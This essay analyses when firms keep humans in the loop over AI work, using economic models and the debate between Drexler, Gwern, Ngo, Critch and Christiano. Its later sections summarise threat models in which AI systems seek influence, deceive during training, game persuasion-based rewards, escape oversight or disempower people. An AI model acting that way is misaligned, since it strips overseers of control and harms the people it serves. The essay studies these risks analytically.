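Suppose a project takes 100 hours of execution and 10 hours of direction and checking, all done by people. If AI does the execution 100 times faster, that part takes one hour, and the project takes 11 hours instead of 110. Even instant execution would leave the 10 human hours, so faster AI cannot speed up the project more than elevenfold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

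An hour of direction was under 1% of the original project, but it is about 9% of the faster one. Making the AI another ten times faster would save 54 minutes, while halving the time spent on direction would save five hours. The firm now has much more reason to speed up the human part.

The limit still applies when a director runs several projects at once. With enough staff, a director could always finish four such projects in a 40-hour week by overlapping them, and with AI the director can still finish only four. The firm saves a great deal of execution labour and each project finishes sooner, but the number of projects still depends on the hours of direction available.

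Software can do some of the work of coordinating AI agents. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, expect workers to take on managerial jobs such as splitting work and resources among AI agents. They also report experiments on automating one of those jobs, dividing a budget between the stages of a coding project. AI agents could estimate how much each stage would gain from more money, but they couldn't reliably find the best split. Feeding their estimates to an ordinary optimization algorithm preserved more of the project's quality than letting an AI agent divide the money directly, especially when the budget was tight. In both cases, a person still had to set the total budget.

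### Managing by exception

Long before AI, firms saved managers' time by sending them only the problems that nobody below them could solve. Alfred Sloan, a head of General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions". Ide and Talamàs (2023) quote him in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* to support the *knowledge hierarchy*, a model that the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. In this model, workers try to solve problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more.

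Let *F* be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and let *h* be the time a manager spends on one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one task. With *n* workers, the questions take up *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) of the manager's time. A fully occupied manager can therefore oversee 1/(*h*(1 − *F*)) workers, a number known as the manager's span. If the manager also has to check every task, the checking time goes into the denominator as well. With *h* = 0.1, the spans are:

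| Share solved below | Span with no checking | Span with a check of 0.02 per task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 95% | 200 | 40 |
| 100% | No limit | 50 |

Better workers greatly increase the span if the manager doesn't check their work. Even a brief check caps the span at 50, and the manager then spends most of their time reading work that is already right. If the workers become ten times faster and the manager doesn't, each question takes ten times as long relative to a task, so the span falls from 50 to 5.

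The version of the model without checking assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A worker who can't solve a problem asks for help, and an unsolved problem produces nothing. An AI agent might instead misread a sales figure and order 4,000 kettles without asking anyone. How much checking a manager can safely skip depends on how often the agents fail and how reliably they recognize their failures.

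Firms can also respond to a slow manager by sending that manager fewer questions. Chen and Suen (2015), in *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages*, found that when problems become more urgent, employees at each level solve harder ones themselves, and the firm has fewer layers, with more people under each manager. They studied human employees, but faster AI would raise the cost of waiting for a manager in much the same way.

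### Who gains when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs added AI agents to this model. People differ in the share of problems they can solve, while all AI agents can solve the same share. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. Autonomous AI can work on problems itself and advise others, whereas non-autonomous AI can only advise people.

The effect of autonomous AI depends on its level of knowledge. If its knowledge matches that of people who did routine work, it takes over routine problems and pushes some of them into handling exceptions. If its knowledge matches that of people who handled exceptions, the least knowledgeable of them move back to routine work. In either case, everyone who still handles exceptions is at least as knowledgeable as the AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because restricting AI to advice leaves some computing power idle.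 The most knowledgeable people also earn more with autonomous AI, while the least knowledgeable do better with AI that only advises, since it helps them without competing for their work. A rule that keeps people in production would therefore reduce output in this model but benefit the least knowledgeable people.

The model also gives the pay of a person who handles exceptions for AI agents. If the person can solve a share *z* of all problems, the AI can solve a share *a*, and a solved problem is worth 1, the pay is (*z* − *a*)/(*h*(1 − *a*)). This is the number of exceptions the person has time for, 1/*h*, multiplied by the share of them the person can solve. With *h* = 0.1, someone who can solve 95% of problems earns 7.5 when the AI can solve 80%, 5 when it can solve 90%, and about 1.7 when it can solve 94%. Someone who can solve every problem keeps earning 10 as the AI improves, because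 each agent has fewer exceptions but the person oversees more agents. That person's pay falls only when the AI can solve every problem too.

This would change if the person had to check every task. With the check of 0.02 per task, when the AI can solve 80% of problems, the person who can solve everything oversees 25 agents and solves the five problems they can't. When the AI can solve 95%, the same person oversees 40 agents but solves only two problems for them. As AI improves, a person who has to check everything contributes less, even if their own skill never falls behind.

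All this assumes that problems run from easy to hard on one scale, so that a person who knows more than the AI can solve every problem the AI can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that it is worth having people handle the AI's failures if they solve those problems more often than problems in general. Suppose a person solves 60% of all problems. If they solve 80% of the problems the AI fails at, the firm should save them for those. If they solve only 40%, the AI's failures are mostly problems that are hard for people too, and the person would be more useful working on ordinary ones.

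### When one weak step spoils the product

The human step can also become more valuable when AI takes over all the steps around it. In economist Michael Kremer's 1993 *O-ring* model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product's quality depends on the quality of every step multiplied together.

Suppose a product has ten steps and people do each one at a quality of 0.9. The product's quality is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If AI does nine of the steps at 0.99, the product's quality rises to 0.82. Raising the remaining human step from 0.9 to 0.95 then adds 0.046, compared with 0.019 when people did all ten steps. Better work on that step is worth more than twice as much because mistakes in the other steps are less likely to spoil it.

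Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have a fixed amount of time, so automating some tasks lets them concentrate on the rest. They show that partial automation can therefore raise labour income. Common measures of exposure to AI add up the risk to each task separately, and Gans and Goldfarb argue that this overstates job losses when tasks depend on each other.

But the same multiplication also increases the reward for automating the last step. If AI could do that step at a quality of 0.99, replacing a person who does it at 0.95 would add 0.037 to the quality of the mostly automated product, compared with 0.015 when people did everything else. The O-ring effect protects people only while they do the remaining step better than a machine, or nearly as well and more cheaply.

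Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can also lead firms to redraw jobs without automating anything, just by reducing the context lost when work changes hands. Demirer and colleagues give an example of such a loss. A university could pay somebody less than a professor to wipe the board, but stopping the lecture to find that person would cost more than it saved. If AI makes handoffs cheaper, professors could hand off some chores. But AI also reduces the skill a broad job requires, which makes it cheaper to keep several tasks together, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will get broader or narrower.

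### Approving plans that only the AI understands

So far the human step has consisted of doing work or catching mistakes. An owner who keeps the open-ended goal also has to approve plans, and the AI may understand those plans much better than the owner does. Aghion and Tirole modelled this situation for a boss and a subordinate. Applied to an owner and an AI system, the owner's expected payoff is:

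*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

*B* is the profit from the owner's best option, and *E* is the chance that the owner learns enough to pick it. Otherwise the owner depends on the AI, which has a chance *e* of knowing what the options are worth. If it does know, it recommends the option that scores best by its own standard, which brings the owner a fraction *α* of *B* on average. The last term, *g*(*E*), is the cost of the owner's effort to learn.

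Suppose the best plan for the shop would make £10,000, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8. An owner who approves the AI's plan without understanding it can expect £7,200, so understanding the options would add up to £2,800. If *e* rises to 0.99 and *α* to 0.95, the owner can expect £9,405 from blind approval, and understanding adds at most £595. A week of study that costs the owner £800 was worthwhile before but no longer is. The owner rationally gives up real authority because the AI has become better and more reliable. But if the best plan were worth £100,000, understanding the options would still add up to £5,950, so the owner should keep studying the biggest decisions.

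Aghion and Tirole list overload, a wide span of control and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and AI could intensify all three. They also note that company directors who start their inquiries only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. An owner who first thinks about next year's stock when the AI presents a finished plan is in a similar position.

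Blind approval makes sense in the model only because *α* is above zero, which means the subordinate's favourite plan is good for the boss on average. If the plan could easily ruin the shop, an owner who didn't understand it would do better to approve nothing. But an owner can't work out *α* from a plan they can't follow, and Hadfield and Koh point out that people can't be sure what today's AI agents are optimizing. The owner has to rely on past results, other checkers, or limits on what any plan can do. Aghion and Tirole mention rules that restrict a subordinate's actions as one way to bring the two parties' interests closer. The shop's margin floor and its £4,000 cap on orders are such rules, and they work even when nobody reads the plan, at least until they go out of date.

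Leaving human subordinates alone also has a benefit. In the model, employees gain less from looking into the options when their boss is more likely to overrule them, so close supervision discourages initiative. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could build AI agents with no inclination to shirk. The owner of such an agent could question its plans as closely as they liked without discouraging it, and the main reason not to would be the time it takes.

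### When a firm keeps the human step

A firm that cares only about profit should keep a human check if

*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of the person's time + cost of the delay

Here *p* is the chance of a serious error in the AI's work, *d* is the chance that the person catches it, and *L* is what the error would cost the firm. Suppose 2% of the shop's kettle orders contain an error that would cost £500, and a check catches half of them. A check then saves £5 on average, so it is worth ten minutes of an £18-an-hour employee's time, which costs £3. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the check saves only £1.25 and costs more than it saves. For a shop lease, where a mistake could cost £100,000, a check would save £250 on average with the same 0.5% error rate and the same chance of catching the error.

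Delay can make a check wasteful even when errors are common. If the shop loses £10 of sales each time a price change waits for the owner, a check that saves £5 isn't worth having even if the owner's time is free. A shop with no close rivals can keep such a check and accept a slightly lower profit, but if its rivals have dropped theirs and cut their prices to match, it has to cover the cost from a much thinner margin. People are therefore most likely to lose frequent, urgent, low-stakes decisions whose errors are easy to reverse, and to keep rare ones whose errors are expensive.

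AI could still take over tasks slowly across a whole economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives conditions under which AI eventually does every task and others under which it doesn't. Even when it does, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. If the share were proportional to one over the number of years, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20 but take until year 40 to halve again.

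A person can also make the work worse. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which work passes through a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct errors or introduce new ones. The best arrangement ranks them by their chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of introducing one, and puts the highest last. A person who corrects 50% of errors and spoils 2% of correct work has a ratio of 25, while an AI system that corrects 60% and spoils 1% has a ratio of 60, so the AI should make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment in which leaving the decision entirely to AI worked better than combining AI with people.

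Copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake, so a second copy could be poor at checking the first. A person who scores lower on average might still catch errors that every copy misses. Because the copies are alike, an error in a widely used system can also affect many firms at once.

Finally, *L* includes only the losses that the firm bears. If the AI orders a batch of kettles with faulty wiring, the shop may only have to pay some refunds, even if a kettle starts a fire that destroys a customer's kitchen. The shop would then drop the check too early from the customer's point of view, unless liability rules make it pay for the kitchen.

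## The dispute over AI services and AI agents

If firms weigh the cost of every human check, people will mostly keep the rare decisions whose errors are expensive. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, predicted a similar division in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). At the time, many writers on AI safety expected research to lead to an *AGI agent*, a single system with artificial general intelligence that could do almost any intellectual work, improve itself and pursue its own goals. Drexler thought people could get the same abilities from many limited AI services, so they would have little practical reason to build the agent.

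### Services that develop other services

Each of Drexler's services does a bounded task for a client, which can be a person or another program. His main example is a translation system, which turns one text into another and stops. It may need to know a lot about history or chemistry to translate well, but that knowledge doesn't give it any other task. If developers reward both translating well and using little computation, training should also discourage other activity, because it would waste computation.

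No fixed list of services could cover everything people might want, so the collection has to include a service that develops new ones. Drexler divides this work into tasks too, such as interpreting a request, asking for clarification, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after people have used it. Suppose the shop's owner wants to predict which kettles customers will return. A development service could ask what counts as a return, build a predictor, test it on last year's sales and hand it over. Its task would then be finished, and the predictor it built can't develop software. General ability belongs to the whole collection, which Drexler calls *comprehensive AI services*.

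Drexler applied the same idea to a standard worry about AGI agents, that a system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He saw no need to give any one system that job. Separate services could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals. People would oversee funding, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and ethical rules often already require.

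### What he forecast and what he recommended

Drexler wrote that his model both describes AI development and recommends a way to do it. He forecast that AI would automate more and more of AI research, that broad services would arrive before AGI agents, and that senior people would keep making the strategic decisions. He recommended that developers stick to task-focused services and avoid giving a single system broad goals until someone has solved the general problem of giving AI the right values.

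He thought the recommendation would still be needed even if the forecasts came true. He wrote that somebody will probably create AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to, and that advanced services would make it easier. So he would not be refuted if someone built an AGI agent. A better test is whether agents with lasting, open-ended aims do valuable work that a set of services can't.

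Drexler's forecast about strategic decisions depends on speed. AI control has a large advantage in missile defence and financial trading, where a slow response can lose everything. Strategy usually allows more time, and he argued that any system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options, which somebody in a hurry could choose between by instinct. People can also approve fast responses in advance, as governments do in nuclear strategy. The shop's owner could authorise the AI to match any rival's kettle price down to £18, and the AI could then react within minutes.

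This is a good argument that people can keep the right to decide, but a weaker one that they will keep control. If an owner picks by instinct from three plans they don't understand, the system that drew up the plans has most of the influence over the decision.

Drexler considered how an AI adviser might abuse its position. If developers reward a pricing adviser for the profit that follows its advice, it can improve its score by recommending better prices or by becoming more persuasive. They could instead reward it for how well a plan would turn out if the owner adopted it, so that being persuasive would not raise its score. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

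### Why tools might lose to agents

Holden Karnofsky proposed an older version of this idea in 2011, which he called "tool AI". A tool works out which action would be best and shows it to a person, while an agent also carries it out. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route that the driver can follow or ignore. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools, both for economic reasons and because they would be more intelligent.

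Part of the economic reason for using AI agents is that waiting for humans slows a system down, which is especially costly in high-frequency trading. Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination and would happily do without both the directions and the driving.

Gwern's best evidence that people can go from helpful to harmful is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the programs and helped by choosing among suggested moves, much as Drexler's decision-makers would. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

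Chess makes it unusually easy to tell when people no longer add anything to a computer's play, because every game has a clear result and players can play thousands of them. A company chooses a five-year strategy once and never learns how the alternatives would have gone. Human strategists may therefore keep their role longer than human chess players did, either because they still contribute something or because nobody can prove that they don't. People have also kept the job of preparing openings, which is encouraging for someone who owns a goal but works slowly, because that preparation happens before the clock starts.

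Gwern's second argument is that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose its own data, experiments and computations. Suppose the shop rejects a batch of kettles if at least three of 20 sampled kettles leak. A fixed procedure tests all 20. A system that chooses when to stop can reject the batch at the third leak, after about six tests on average if half the kettles leak. Similar choices exist throughout modern AI. Language models, for example, use a mechanism called attention to focus on the most relevant parts of a text.

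Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough to make up for its losses from exploring. The second assumption is safer for a kettle test than for a missile, where a single wrong action could do more harm than all the agent's gains could offset.

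Neither the proof nor the examples show that a system needs an open-ended aim. The kettle tester finishes sooner because it chooses its own data. Drexler's services can include agents of this kind, as long as their tasks have an end. Gwern's second argument is therefore a good reason to give AI systems freedom within a task, while the economic argument is the reason to think people may not keep setting the tasks.

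AI products have moved a long way from tools towards agents. Claude Duet, for example, continues delegated work while the user is away, unlike Google Maps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, observes that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it. Gwern was right about this. But users still mostly delegate jobs with a stated result, so the products' popularity is not yet evidence of demand for systems with lasting aims of their own.

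### Whether long-range planning can be a service

One of the main objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) was that directing a company has a less obvious end than translating a page. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. But something would have to combine the services to do new kinds of work. Ngo thought this overseer would need to understand the world broadly, plan at a superhuman level and perhaps run for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor its plans. If it also had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them.

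A planner can be a bounded service in the sense that it could spend five minutes writing a five-year plan for the shop and then stop. But the plan may contain steps that nobody would want. Commenting on AI researcher Rohin Shah's LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Wei Dai asked why a planner with a time limit couldn't produce a plan for curing cancer that involved deceiving people or even killing everyone. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the planner, and that people could find and fix them more easily in a plan, but admitted to having trouble explaining why this made such a difference. Wei Dai pointed out that somebody in a hurry could remove the human-readable version and connect the planner directly to a system that carries out plans.

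The safety of a bounded planner therefore depends on someone checking the plan before anything acts on it. That check has the same drawbacks as other human steps, and the planner's time limit does not stop people from skipping it.

Drexler later answered by proposing to divide planning among competing AI models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the end of 2025, he compares this to how institutions have built spacecraft. Several models propose plans, others look for flaws, and people choose. Specialized systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, and people revise the plan as results come in. Rival critics should catch more bad plans than the owner would alone, but the owner still has to choose. Ngo had expected an answer like this in 2019, and thought the real disagreement was whether a planner made of bounded parts could compete with one that wasn't.

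Products in late 2026 weaken the separation between planning and acting, though they don't settle that disagreement. A planner agent usually starts other agents on the work straight away, so the user may never read its plan. Runs are also getting longer. If the length of task that AI can complete half the time keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow from one working day to a full working year in less than five years. A year-long task is still bounded, but a lot can go wrong before it ends.

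### Many services or one general system

Ngo and Shah both doubted that separately built services could match a system trained *end to end*. In end-to-end training, developers train one system on the whole job instead of deciding what each part should do and joining the parts. Shah noted that this approach had already beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language. He expected services to come first because structured methods need less computing power, but he thought integrated systems would later overtake them on most tasks.

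Ngo used his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. In Simon's terms, the two are too strongly coupled. Many services would also need the same basic abilities, so it might be cheaper to build one system that had them all.

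In a reply that Shah posted with his permission, Drexler argued that the single system only looks simpler. An agent that can both design aircraft and translate Japanese must contain whatever each task requires, and putting it all in one opaque system hides the complexity without removing it. This is true, but it is consistent with Ngo and Shah's claim that training finds better internal divisions than people do. A system can be complicated and hard to inspect and still outperform a tidy set of parts.

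Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth about how AI models would be built. Drexler expected that developers would, or easily could, build services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design as "substantially distinct computational systems". The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this idea in *Book Review* (2019), writing that asking a campaign-running service to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. As of late 2026, people routinely ask the same general model to do tasks as different as these.

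Drexler was more accurate about how people *use* the models. Developers give a general model a limited job through its instructions, and often run several copies on different jobs at once. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with realizing before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as many improving services. In a later issue, Clark quotes a start-up, Noeri, which reports that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform leading models at lower cost. This is some evidence for Drexler's preference for many components, although the small model in charge is also a modest version of Ngo's overseer.

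Using general models for narrow jobs makes a bounded task a weaker safeguard than it was in Drexler's translation example. A system that can only translate cannot reprice the kettles, but a general model assigned to order stock probably could, so the shop has to restrict it with permissions, budgets and monitoring. Drexler was right that broad knowledge is compatible with narrow behaviour, but somebody has to keep the restrictions up to date.

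### Whether people would ask for an agent anyway

Alexander thought there would probably be pressure eventually to build the open-ended agent. A service trained on past examples might make a factory 10% more efficient, while an agent that could invent new strategies might do much better. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train, since developers could let them learn in simulated worlds, much as evolution produced people.

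Ngo described how the pressure might work inside a company. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It could merge the two systems and tell the combined system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

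Drexler's 2019 forecast allowed for something similar. He expected senior people to keep their authority unless others forced them out, perhaps after more powerful people had lost trust in them. For a chief executive, those people include the shareholders. If a rival firm run mostly by AI made more money for several years, shareholders might replace an executive who insisted on reading every plan, however much the executive wanted to stay in charge.

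*Framework for a Hypercapable World* still leaves the choice among plans to people, and says that neither large nor small projects require agents with open-ended objectives. Drexler writes that so-called agentic products organize work on tasks instead of pursuing goals autonomously. But he also predicts that AI will break many apparent bottlenecks by replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organizations. A committee that takes three weeks to choose a plan is such a bottleneck. Drexler gives good reasons to think people *could* keep choosing, but he doesn't show that a firm where they did would keep up with one that left the choice to AI.

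Drexler produced the essay using a small version of the arrangement he recommends. Claude, a general-purpose AI model, picked out and summarized the central ideas from his 27 earlier articles, and he steered the revisions and edited the result. He could tell whether the summary was right because he had written the articles. An owner who receives an AI's summary of 27 reports written by other AIs would have much less basis for judging it.

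## Whether a system of bounded parts can pursue an unbounded aim

A company's system of AI agents may never finish, even if every agent in it has a job that ends. Suppose the housewares shop assigns ten AI agents one product line each. Each agent changes its line's price once, by 2% up or down, and stops. A small program, called an outer loop, waits for the week's sales, keeps the changes that raised profit, reverses the others and starts ten new agents.

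Suppose, for simplicity, that all ten lines sell as the kettle did after the rival cut its price, and that they don't affect each other's sales. Each item costs the shop £13. At £20 the shop sells 40 of each a week, and every £1 off the price adds 25 sales. The owner has lifted the 35% margin floor, and the agents choose at random whether to raise or cut a price. From £20, a 40p rise would reduce a line's weekly profit from £280 to £222, so the loop would reverse it, while a 40p cut would increase profit to £330, so the loop would keep it.

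| Cuts kept | Price | Weekly sales | Weekly profit per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20.00 | 40 | £280 |
| 1 | £19.60 | 50 | £330 |
| 3 | £18.82 | 69 | £404 |
| 5 | £18.08 | 88 | £447 |
| 7 | £17.36 | 106 | £462 |
| 8 | £17.02 | 115 | £460 |

Half the guesses are wrong, so seven kept cuts take about 14 rounds. The ten lines then make about £4,620 a week instead of £2,800. None of the agents has profit as a goal or needs to know what profit is. Only the loop's comparison of one week with the next refers to profit.

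The climb ends near £17.36 because the agents can change only prices. If the loop could also order bounded tasks such as finding a cheaper supplier or a site for a second shop, there would nearly always be another task that might raise profit. Even with prices alone, the loop keeps ordering rounds indefinitely, and if the rival changes its price, the shop's prices start moving again.

### Who runs the loop, and when it stops

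If the owner compares the figures each week and applies the same rule, the prices change in the same way, so having a person in the loop doesn't by itself make the aim bounded. The owner makes a difference only by judging on some other basis, for example by rejecting a change that makes money by confusing customers.

A stopping rule makes the aim bounded. If the program is set to stop once the ten product lines make £4,000 a week, it does so after keeping about three price cuts per line, with the kettle at £18.82. The shop then makes about £600 a week less than it would at the best prices. As with Simon's satisficing buyer, the aim stays bounded only while nobody keeps raising the target.

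When rivals change their prices more often, the owner's review and the stopping rule both cost the shop more. Searching in weekly rounds loses the shop roughly £1,000 in profit per line compared with starting at the best price, while daily rounds would lose it about £150. If the rival changes its price every fortnight, weekly rounds never reach the best price before it moves again.

But a loop can't usefully run faster than the evidence arrives. Chance alone could easily move weekly sales of 40 up or down by six, so the shop would sometimes misread even a week's figures, and changes made daily would be judged mostly on luck. A person's weekly review may therefore be about as fast as anyone could learn in the small shop. It is a serious handicap for a large online seller, which has thousands of sales an hour to learn from.

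### Firms that look like maximizers

Somebody wrote the shop's loop, but a market can produce a similar effect without anybody writing one. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still travelling are on that road, and they look as if they chose wisely. Similarly, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

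Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its first winner loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

The economist Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximize profit, as Blume and Easley recount in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Economists could then treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if no manager was trying to.

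In Alchian's own version, a firm needs only positive profits to survive. He compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Shops whose slow human owners keep the open-ended aim can therefore survive as long as their rivals are slow too, or as long as they still cover their costs. Competition alone removes the human step only when that step leads to losses, although investors may lose patience sooner.

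The economist Sidney Winter, who spent much of his career on this question, was sceptical of Friedman's version. In *Competition and Selection* (1987), he called the selection argument an informal "crutch" for standard theory. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that his early models of an evolving industry supported Friedman's conclusion only under assumptions, several of which Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify when selection would favour maximizers.

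One requirement is a market that stays much the same. Winter and Richard Nelson pointed out in 1982 that the most profitable rule under one set of conditions may not be the most profitable under another. Selection also needs time. If two firms reinvest their profits and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%, the faster-growing firm takes about 38 years to double in size relative to the other. If the best way to run a shop changes every ten years, selection will always favour an outdated method.

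Selection may not even favour profit. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which owners who maximize their expected payout withdraw so much money that a run of losses eventually bankrupts the firm. More cautious firms last longer. In Blume and Easley's own 2002 model, growing firms change market prices and therefore which firms are profitable, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

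AI could make selection faster, because a company can copy a successful pricing agent overnight but needs years to train a manager. AI could also make market conditions change faster. So market selection is a much less reliable outer loop than the shop's program, and it doesn't show that every firm must end up maximizing profit.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, extended this kind of reasoning to an economy run largely by AI in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group eats. Thomas Krendl Gilbert,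 who gave Critch input on the concept, explained that one can predict the outcome of such a process better from roles, such as producer and consumer, than from facts about particular agents.

Critch's main story is the *production web*. Companies adopt AI management software, and companies without it begin to fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need people's work or supplies. Their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. All three versions end the same way because competition acts as a control loop that removes slower ways of producing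 things.

In another pair of stories, two countries install systems to detect attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. A false alarm leads to the same war in both. Like a shop owner who applies the loop's own rule, the people on duty don't change the result by being there.

In the production web story, though, it isn't obvious how production becomes an end in itself if every company's AI does what the owners want. A fully automated company could produce as cheaply as its rivals and still pay the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on anything they valued. Boards might gradually make production an end in itself by telling their AI systems to check in less often, because each meeting slows the company. The systems would then make thousands of small trade-offs that the boards would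 have made differently. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but none would want to go first. A treaty or a law could in principle fix this failure to reach an agreement.

Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes with a more precise mechanism. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or more AI, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest. Buyers can't perfectly tell the mutants from machines that work properly, so market prices can't steer resources away from them. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI making AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

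Critch did not think all such processes were bad. He endorsed a proposal for competition among providers of AI regulation and suggested learning from organizations with unusually good safety records, whose routines keep working when the staff change. For harmful processes, he recommended reducing competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safer.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Critch's control loop rewards production, but a loop can reward only what its designers or market can measure. The shop's program compares one week's profit with the next. If agents could also choose suppliers, one might switch to a kettle that costs £1 less and breaks after six months. The loop would keep the change because profit rose that week, and customers would return the broken kettles long after the agent had stopped.

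Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI could leave a whole society pursuing measurable goals that nobody wanted for their own sake. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime. It works badly for preventing crime, because hiding crimes also improves the figures. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well society can pursue the two kinds of goal. People would notice some failures and improve the measures, but Christiano expected the system to become too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

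The second half of Christiano's argument concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because good performance leads people to give it more responsibility. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. They are more likely because many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, but developers train systems gradually, so good behaviour might become established before a system could deceive anybody.

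Christiano thought the same thing could happen in "a whole economy of interacting agents", where engineers adjusting an automated company would play the role of the training algorithm. He suggested that avoiding end-to-end training might help prevent influence-seeking, because people would understand the parts better. But if influence-seeking appeared anyway, an economy of many separate systems would give it more places to spread.

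In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he explained why people might be unable to reverse the change later. If they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from trying.

Readers of the 2019 post complained that it gave few concrete details, and the post doesn't establish how large the gap between measures and aims would become. Firms already correct some bad measures. A shop that loses money on returns in June can start counting returns in the loop. This works if the damage shows up in some figure while it can still be reversed, and if somebody still has the time and knowledge to trace broken kettles to a supplier change in January.

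### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano wrote mainly about what AI systems would pursue. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why companies and governments serve people at all. They do so partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and people spend those wages on things they want. Governments also need taxpayers, and companies need willing staff.

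If AI does the work, institutions lose one reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to become uncompetitive. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. Some of this could start before AI is good enough to do the work. If a firm expects AI to take over pricing, it has little reason to train people in pricing, and it will then have fewer people who can check the AI's work.

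*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from August 2025, objects that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital. Competition may push owners to stop overseeing their AI systems, but not to give those systems the money. The notes therefore predict extreme concentration of wealth and power among people. They estimate that *everybody* losing power while AI reliably does what its users want is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems where things were heading and agree to change course.

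This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose power, but it gives little support to a division of labour between people and AI. According to the notes, too, people will do almost none of the work or decision-making, which is welcome if the AI is trustworthy. On this account, the owner who moved to Portugal would keep the profits. The dispute is about whether the AI would still run the shop for the owner's benefit.

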